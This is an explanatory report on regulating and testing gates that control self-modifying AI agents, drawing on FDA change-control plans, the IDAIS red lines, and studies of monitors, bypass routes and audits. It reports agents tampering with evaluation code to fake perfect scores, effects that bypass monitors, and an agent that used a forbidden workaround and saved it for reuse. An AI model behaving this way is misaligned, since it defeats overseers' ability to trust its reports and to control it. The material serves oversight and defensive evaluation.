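Medical regulators can already approve changes before anyone has made them. In the United States, a company generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is a poor fit for diagnostic software that improves with new data. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the law on medical devices. It lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The company can then make any change consistent with the plan without a new application.

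The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The first lists the specific changes the company intends to make. The second explains how the company will develop, test and introduce them, with the criteria for success written in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks. Software may introduce the changes automatically, so a plan can cover a device that continues to learn in use. The FDA's current version of the guidance, which the law firm Knobbe Martens dates to 18 August 2025, keeps these three parts.

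Companies must follow the statute and any plan the FDA has authorised, but the guidance isn't binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. According to the FDA, departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". Federal law prohibits putting such devices into interstate commerce, and the agency can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

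A plan of this kind works much like a ceiling with conditions for increases below it. A person outside the system decides in advance which changes are acceptable and what evidence each one needs. Significant changes outside the plan, and changes to the plan itself, generally need a new submission. Under the guidance, the software should also be tested on data that wasn't used in training, generally from other sites, which makes it hard for the software to produce its own evidence. But the company controls the evidence, because it runs the tests, and it profits from a good result. The threat of legal action is partly meant to keep the company honest.

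One provision of section 515C guards against a series of small changes moving the standard for new devices without anyone reviewing the total. Many devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. The changed version can be used only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. A gate can guard against the same gradual drift by comparing each proposal with the original grant of authority.

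Systems that resemble agents may need different rules. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices built with generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that such devices could change through their model, their prompts, their guardrails and the logic that coordinates their steps. Most of these are parts of a harness. The agency is considering whether to assess devices somewhat as hospitals assess and credential physicians, and whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

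The second idea would work badly for a self-modifying system wherever its effects are irreversible, because monitoring may reveal the harm too late. None of this is policy yet. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance and that comments are due by 19 October 2026.

Other countries may move towards the same model. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes new software guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which aims to harmonise national rules. The forum can't legislate, so its guidance has legal effect only where a national regulator adopts it.

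### The Beijing red line on self-improvement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists, proposed a much broader rule in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI systems should not "be able to" copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and "assistance". The rule covers making exact copies and creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

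The kind of gate described so far would not satisfy a strict reading of this rule, because it can accept improvements without human approval as long as they don't widen the system's authority. On that reading, the loop in *Self-Harness* would cross the red line whenever it kept an edit automatically, even one that only told the agent to stop repeating itself. A looser reading would count approval given in advance, so a person who had approved the loop and its limits would also have approved the edits it keeps. The statement doesn't specify whether advance approval is enough, or how much a person must do for it to count as "assistance".

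The words "be able to" also make the requirement strict, because an instruction not to self-improve wouldn't be enough if the system could ignore it. A gate outside the system comes closer to meeting the requirement, provided the system has no other way to change itself.

The statement has no legal force. It recommends that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds, make access to global markets depend on rules that enforce the red lines, and put the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also recommends requiring developers to show their national authorities that their systems won't cross such lines.

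The group has since met in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the London declaration, which addresses AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse and lists loss of control over autonomous systems among the remaining challenges.

If the owner of a coding agent had to approve every improvement, they would face the flood of requests that the gate is meant to prevent. The FDA's approach is easier to adapt. The owner could write into the grant that the agent may edit one test file for a day if a program outside the agent confirms that the test calls a function the owner has removed. The agent must not be able to remove the function itself, or it could create the evidence at will. Any other request to edit the tests would still need its own sign-off.

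## Testing a gate and reading its record

Anyone reviewing a gate, such as an owner or an outside auditor, will probably start with its log. The log shows how many proposals the gate accepted, refused and forwarded, but not how many of the accepted ones widened the system's authority, because a widening that the gate missed looks like any other acceptance. To find those, the reviewer needs test proposals with known correct verdicts and independent records of what the system did.

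### Four measures

Suppose a test contains W proposals that would widen authority without permission and H proposals that wouldn't widen it at all. If the gate accepts m of the first group and refuses f of the second, then

miss rate = m / W

false refusal rate = f / H

Many papers report recall instead, which is 1 minus the miss rate. The judge should ask for both the miss rate and the false refusal rate from the same configuration, because a gate can avoid all misses by refusing everything, or all false refusals by accepting everything. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security layer for agents, shows how much the settings can change the false refusal rate. The system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration, but 18 at maximum security. A classifier trained on the text of attacks caused 14 of those 18 refusals by mistaking ordinary actions, such as writing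 a file, for attacks.

False refusals can also weaken security. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users who repeatedly encounter them may turn the safeguard off or grant broader permissions. Refusing a useful increase, such as the email access that Progent's assistant needed, doesn't count as a false refusal, since the change would have widened the system's authority. These refusals are worth counting separately because a large number of them suggests that the grant is too narrow for the job.

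A small test is weak evidence that a gate is reliable. If a gate makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A gate that makes no errors in 50 cases could therefore have an error rate of nearly 6%. Showing that a gate misses fewer than one in a thousand changes that widen authority requires testing it on about 3,000 planted changes of that kind, with no misses. Even then, the test cases have to resemble the proposals the gate will receive.

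The third measure is the number of protected effects that bypass the monitor. These effects don't appear in the monitor's own log, so the judge has to compare the log with a record kept elsewhere. If the paid service bills the coding agent's owner for 112 calls made on a day when the monitor approved 100, 12 calls bypassed it.

A list of routes can't replace this comparison. *Matoi* (2026) reports 360 test runs of an authorisation system for agents. In the 135 runs with proper coverage, the researchers observed no unauthorised effects and no false denials. In another 45, the system relied on an inventory of routes wrongly marked as complete. A hidden program made 45 unauthorised changes, and none of the three checking strategies detected it, because all of them relied on the inventory. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested its own inventory by introducing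 24 single faults, such as a missing route or an added bypass, and its software rejected every one. The paper acknowledges that this test can't show whether the inventory matches the installed system.

A bypass counts as a failure even if it does no harm. Some of the unrecorded changes in *Matoi* happened to stay within the permitted limits, but the next change made by the same route might exceed them.

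The last measure is delay. The judge should see separate figures for the monitor, the gate's automatic tests and any human queue. Soni measured an added 0.021 milliseconds per request, compared with about 270 milliseconds for the model's own work. Testing behaviour is far slower. The *Self-Healing Harness*, which replays old cases and scores the agent after every turn, made runs take roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. An average can hide a few very slow verdicts, so the judge should also see the delay for the slowest 1%.

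*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) adds two useful measures: whether the stated reason for a verdict was correct, and at what stage the software caught the change. Suppose the gate refuses proposal D, the agent's request for a stored credential, because of a formatting error in its manifest. The verdict is right, but the agent can fix the error and try again.

### Exhaustive checks on a small model

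Tests on examples can miss a rare sequence of events. If the rules are simple enough, a program can check every situation that could arise in a small model of them.

A toy model can test the rule that the gate activates only the version it checked. In the model, the agent submits a change and may edit it once before activation. The gate can check the current version at any time and, for simplicity, accepts whatever it checks. It activates the change only if the current version is the one it accepted, and the run then ends. A checking program starts from the initial state and tries every possible step from each state it reaches until no new states appear. It finds eight states, and no unchecked version is active in any of them.

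If an engineer deletes the comparison and any earlier acceptance is enough, the program finds a ninth state, in which the edited version is active although the gate checked only the original. This state is four steps away: submit, check, edit, activate.

Soni applied this method to the core of Antahkarana, his runtime, in which the monitor issues a single-use token for each action it allows. The model also includes a supervisor that can pause or stop an agent. It has 291 reachable states, and three rules hold in all of them:

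- No action takes place without a matching, unexpired token that the monitor issued in the same time step.
- Once a supervisor's order to pause or stop has arrived, the agent does nothing in any later time step.
- No token works twice.

A checker with a bug might pass every model, so a pass alone doesn't show that a model is sound. Soni therefore built a broken version of the model for each rule and required the checker to reject it. The checker found a 4-step sequence leading to an action that bypassed the monitor, an 8-step sequence leading to an action after the supervisor's order, and a 5-step sequence leading to a reused token. It tries all shorter sequences before longer ones, so these are the shortest routes to each failure, which makes them easier for an engineer to follow. The broken versions stay in the test suite, so a test will fail if a later bug stops the checker from finding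 these faults.

The model can also drift from the software it describes. To detect this, Soni replays records of the runtime's behaviour through the model, and a release fails its tests if the model rejects any of them. The model accepted a million legal sequences and rejected a bypass that he wrote by hand. The million sequences were synthetic, however, so they mainly show that the model isn't too strict.

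Soni concedes that the proof covers only a small model. The proof could miss a fault that appears only in a larger or longer run than the model allows. The model also leaves out the learned risk scores, so a harmful action with a low score would get a valid token without breaking any of the three rules. The live system's own alarms check only a sample of events.

He also concedes that he designed and graded every test himself. The runtime blocked all 432 hidden-instruction attacks in his collection, but an outsider might have thought of attacks he didn't include. He plans a public challenge for attackers and a long deployment with pass marks fixed in advance, but neither was complete when he published.

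### Planting faults in the whole gate

Breaking something on purpose also works for software too large to check exhaustively. In mutation testing, engineers introduce one small fault at a time and count how many the tests detect.

*Text2NGAC* (2026) shows that a working checker can miss an entire kind of fault. Its software uses language models to extract access-control policies from text, then checks the result with a verifier. The researchers planted eight kinds of fault, and the verifier detected none of the faults of one kind. They had released the verifier without noticing this gap, and its normal output would not have revealed it. After they fixed the gap, the verifier detected all the faults of that kind and raised no false alarms on the original policies.

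The planted faults should include changes that loosen permissions and changes that tighten them. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) includes policy changes that silently relax restrictions and others that silently remove needed permissions. For a gate, each planted widening could be paired with a harmless edit to the same line of the grant. One proposal might let the coding agent write to the test folder as well as the source folder, while the other replaces the source folder with a list of every folder inside it. The gate should reject only the first.

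*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) tests whether its software can ignore changes unrelated to authority and react to those that alter it. It does not test changes that touch the authorisation settings but leave authority the same. A gate is most likely to make false refusals in those cases.

The scoring also needs rules. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) pairs each planted fault with the smallest example that exposes it and the reason the software should give for refusing. A fault that only spoils a file's hash earns no credit, because any integrity check would catch it. The researchers don't count a run that crashes or has incomplete records as a refusal or an acceptance. Otherwise, a gate that crashed on every difficult proposal could appear to have a perfect record.

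### The harness-tampering audit

Comparing permissions can't detect an edit that falsifies a test score. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tested whether language models can detect such edits. In its opening example, two lines in a long and mostly harmless change replace the agent's measured accuracy with a perfect score before the software saves the result.

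An edit counts as tampering if it breaks any of seven conditions. Measurements must support the conclusions drawn from them, records must match what happened, and calculations must follow their set procedure. Actions must stay within access boundaries. Protected files must stay intact, every item must be labeled with its true source, and all required parts must be present.

Real changes come without reliable labels, so the researchers planted edits in recorded changes from three self-modifying systems. GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the edits in pairs. The two edits in a pair are in the same place and seem to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks a condition. This makes it harder for an auditor to succeed by recognising Sol's style, though it may not remove that advantage completely. Three of the eight auditor models came from the GPT 5.6 family, including Sol itself.

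When the researchers pointed to an edit and asked whether it was tampering, the eight models were right 53.7% to 90.4% of the time. Guessing gives about 50%. A harder task, closer to a gate's work, was to find the bad lines in a complete change. The models found 24.8% to 86.7% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 0.2% to 35.2% of their harmless counterparts. Extra training raised one small model's recall from 48.2% to 83.4%, but the model then also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits.

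Wang and colleagues then ran GPT 5.6 Luna, a cheaper auditor, on the published records of five systems. The table shows the share of iterations in which Luna flagged at least one edit.

| System | Iterations flagged |
|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| ADAS | 84.6% |

These rates cover seven kinds of violation, only one of which is exceeding an access boundary, so they don't measure how often authority was widened. Wang and colleagues don't state that violation's share of the flags in their text. The largest shares they do state belong to other violations: broken procedure in HyperAgents (50%) and ADAS (41%), wrong sources in AFlow (48%) and inaccurate records in the Darwin Gödel Machine (27%). Even an exact share would be doubtful, because Luna named the right violation for only 46.0% of the planted faults, with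 missed faults counted as wrong.

Luna also makes mistakes, and the chance of a false flag grows with the number of edits in an iteration. Its false-positive rate on the harmless twins was 6.3% per edit. If that rate applied to ordinary edits and the errors were independent, a clean iteration with ten edits would have about a 48% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.937¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, since the researchers designed the twins to resemble tampering. They also inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand to judge whether its results on planted edits carry over to real changes. Still, some of the differences between systems could reflect how many edits each one makes per iteration.

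Human review can show that a machine's flags are false alarms. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) studied whether coding agents obey written rules. A person who did not know the automatic checker's verdicts reviewed its 31 findings about the agents' messages and rejected all of them as false alarms, but overturned none of its flags for crossing a boundary. Anyone judging a gate should therefore ask for a blind human review of a sample of flags, with separate results for each kind, before relying on flag rates.

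In the two audited systems with the longest runs, some flagged edits entered within the first ten iterations and were still part of the best agent after 80 to 100. HyperAgents' final best agents carried 5.2 flagged edits on average. Even if many flags are wrong, this persistence matters because a gate's early mistake may also last as long as the system does. The judge should therefore have the whole current version examined as well as the latest changes.

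### When widening is rare

Even a fairly good auditor raises mostly false alarms if few proposals widen authority. Suppose a system submits 1,000 proposals and 20 of them would widen its authority. An auditor with Luna's recall of 74.9% and false-positive rate of 6.3% would catch about 15 of the 20 and miss 5, but it would also flag about 62 of the 980 harmless proposals. Only about one in five of its 77 flags would be correct.

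The 2% base rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for a self-modifying system in general use. The error rates come from planted edits of all seven kinds, so an auditor could do better or worse on real widenings.

If p is the share of proposals that widen authority, r the recall and q the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

rp / (rp + q(1 − p)).

If 200 of the 1,000 proposals were widenings instead of 20, about three out of four of the same auditor's flags would be correct. A developer who tests a gate on equal numbers of good and bad changes will therefore see a far smaller share of false alarms among its flags than its users do.

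The next table applies the error rates of several auditors to the 20 widenings and 980 harmless proposals.

| Auditor | Recall | False positives | Widenings caught | Harmless proposals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | 15 | 62 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | 17 | 91 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after training | 83.4% | 81.2% | 17 | 796 |

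Sol catches about two more widenings than Luna and flags about 29 more harmless proposals. In Wang and colleagues' test, Sol cost $244 to run, compared with $7.90 for Luna.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a gate that accepted all 1,000 proposals would be correct on 980 of them, while Luna would be correct on 933.

A solver can find every widening in the declared permissions, so an auditor model is useful mainly for proposals the solver can't classify. But once the solver has removed those widenings, they are rarer among the remaining proposals. If only five remain, the auditor catches about four and still flags about 62 harmless proposals, so roughly 6% of its flags are correct. The auditor can direct people's attention or trigger extra tests in a sandbox, but it misses too many widenings to decide alone whether a system gets more authority.

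### Refusals in two working systems

The *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* has the larger record. Its agents proposed 2,306 rules for their own behaviour, and the gate refused 1,062. It refused 383 of those based on replays. Of these, 172 hadn't fixed the failure that prompted them. The other 211, described earlier, fixed their target but damaged protected behaviour.

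This is good evidence that agents often propose changes with harmful side effects, but it concerns regressions in task performance, not authority. A rule that told an agent to stop asking before it sent emails could pass every replay if the scores didn't drop. The researchers also assumed that the agent wouldn't try to get around the gate. They didn't measure how the same kind of rules performed without the gate's tests, so they can't say how much those tests improved results.

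A lack of refusals can be misleading. The software refused no rules in its four runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but the proposals there weren't necessarily better. The software couldn't replay old cases, so it instead checked whether a failure recurred in the next three sessions, a weaker test that didn't look for side effects.

Another part shows that rules approved one at a time can together lower performance. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness at first scored 0.017 above an unmodified agent on a scale from 0 to 1. By the last quarter of the run, it scored 0.016 below, and the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. A separate check of the whole rule set didn't stop the decline because it replayed only cases that had already failed in some way and looked for a drop of at least 0.05 on a single case. A small loss spread over many tasks doesn't produce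 a drop that large on any one of them.

During development, the researchers also read the explanations behind the scores and found that the scoring models were marking agents down for using the harness's own read-only tools. This complaint appeared in 14% of the explanations they sampled and fell to 0.17% after they rewrote the instructions.

*Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026) provides the other record. The researchers' software proposed changes to a coding system's written rules after every ten pieces of work, and a gate called the Notary judged each proposal. The Notary admitted 55 of 89 proposals. Of the 34 it refused, 8 cited review comments that didn't exist, 25 had too little evidence, and 1 contradicted another rule. In a trial run, the Notary refused a planted proposal that lacked proper support all five times.

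Catching the eight invented citations took only a program that looked up each comment's number. A gate that accepts evidence for a wider permission should check citations the same way before anyone reads the argument. However, none of the 34 refusals concerned authority, and the same language model wrote and judged the proposals.

The admitted rules brought no measurable benefit. On held-out test tasks, the system solved 62 of 240 before it learned any rules and 56 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues suggest that each proposal should state the rule's expected effect, and that the gate should remove the rule if that effect doesn't appear. Their Notary never deleted a rule. Unused permissions could also lapse, as Zhang and Zhang propose.

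Their log is a good model for a gate's record. The software only adds to it, so it can't lose entries. Each entry holds the text before and after the change, the evidence, the decision and the reason. Anyone can therefore recount the refusals. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a decision log that also records the authority withheld. This may be the most useful field for a gate, since an owner could see at once, for example, that ten refusals all concerned the test folder.

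### What to ask for

A person who has to approve a gate, or decide whether to keep one, could ask its maintainers for the following:

1. The miss rate and the false refusal rate for the same version and settings, with the number of test cases and the name of whoever wrote them.
2. Results on planted widenings and harmless twins from someone who didn't build the gate, including policies that use new wording for the same permissions.
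3. A deliberately broken version of the gate, and proof that the tests reject it.
4. A list of every route to a protected effect, which someone has checked against the installed system, and a regular comparison of the monitor's log with bills and other outside records.
5. Evidence for the assumptions behind any claimed guarantee. For a system that makes copies of itself, Zhu and Wang list complete mediation, authenticated records, an accurate description of effects and a full ancestry for every version.
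6. A demonstration that the gate refuses changes to its verifier, logs and approval rules, and that people have a separate way to update them, as Zhang and Zhang recommend.
7. A demonstration of what the gate does when a test crashes, a solver runs out of time or the ledger is unreachable.
8. The typical and the slowest delay for the monitor, the gate and the human queue.
9. A comparison of the system's present authority with the original grant, and not only with the previous version.
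10. The log itself, with the reason for each verdict and the authority withheld.

The tests need repeating whenever the gate, the monitor or the underlying model changes. No gate for arbitrary code can catch every change that widens the system's authority and also allow every harmless one, so if a developer claims that a gate does both, the test was too small or too easy.

### Warning signs

A gate that never refuses anything is suspect, because its checks may be too loose. AllPath's checks rejected none of 56 revisions, and the Notary's limit on the length of its rules never blocked a change, because the longest set used 820 of the 3,000 tokens allowed. Planting a few proposals that a gate should refuse can show within a day whether its checks are too loose or the earlier proposals were all acceptable.

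If the log shows a run of refusals for nearly identical proposals followed by an acceptance, the system may have found a wording that the gate misclassifies. A person should compare the accepted version with the refused ones. A growing share of timeouts and unclassifiable changes is also a bad sign, even though the gate refuses them all, because owners who tire of those refusals may loosen the default.

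Reviewers also need to read the agent's own memory and skills. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a reported incident in which an agent found a way around the rules of its task environment, used it despite an instruction not to, and saved it for later. Further rounds of self-improvement then refined the workaround. A saved skill that relies on an unlisted route is evidence that the monitor doesn't cover everything, even if the gate scores well on its tests.

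Some signs that a gate is not working appear in how people use it. Owners may raise ceilings soon after each refusal, reviewers may approve long changes within seconds, or maintainers may add exceptions for proposals that keep failing. None of this changes the miss rate on the test set, which measures only the program.

The most serious sign is an effect that appears in an outside record but has no matching approval. Even one unexplained charge or network connection shows that a route around the monitor exists, and the owner should stop accepting proposals until somebody finds it.
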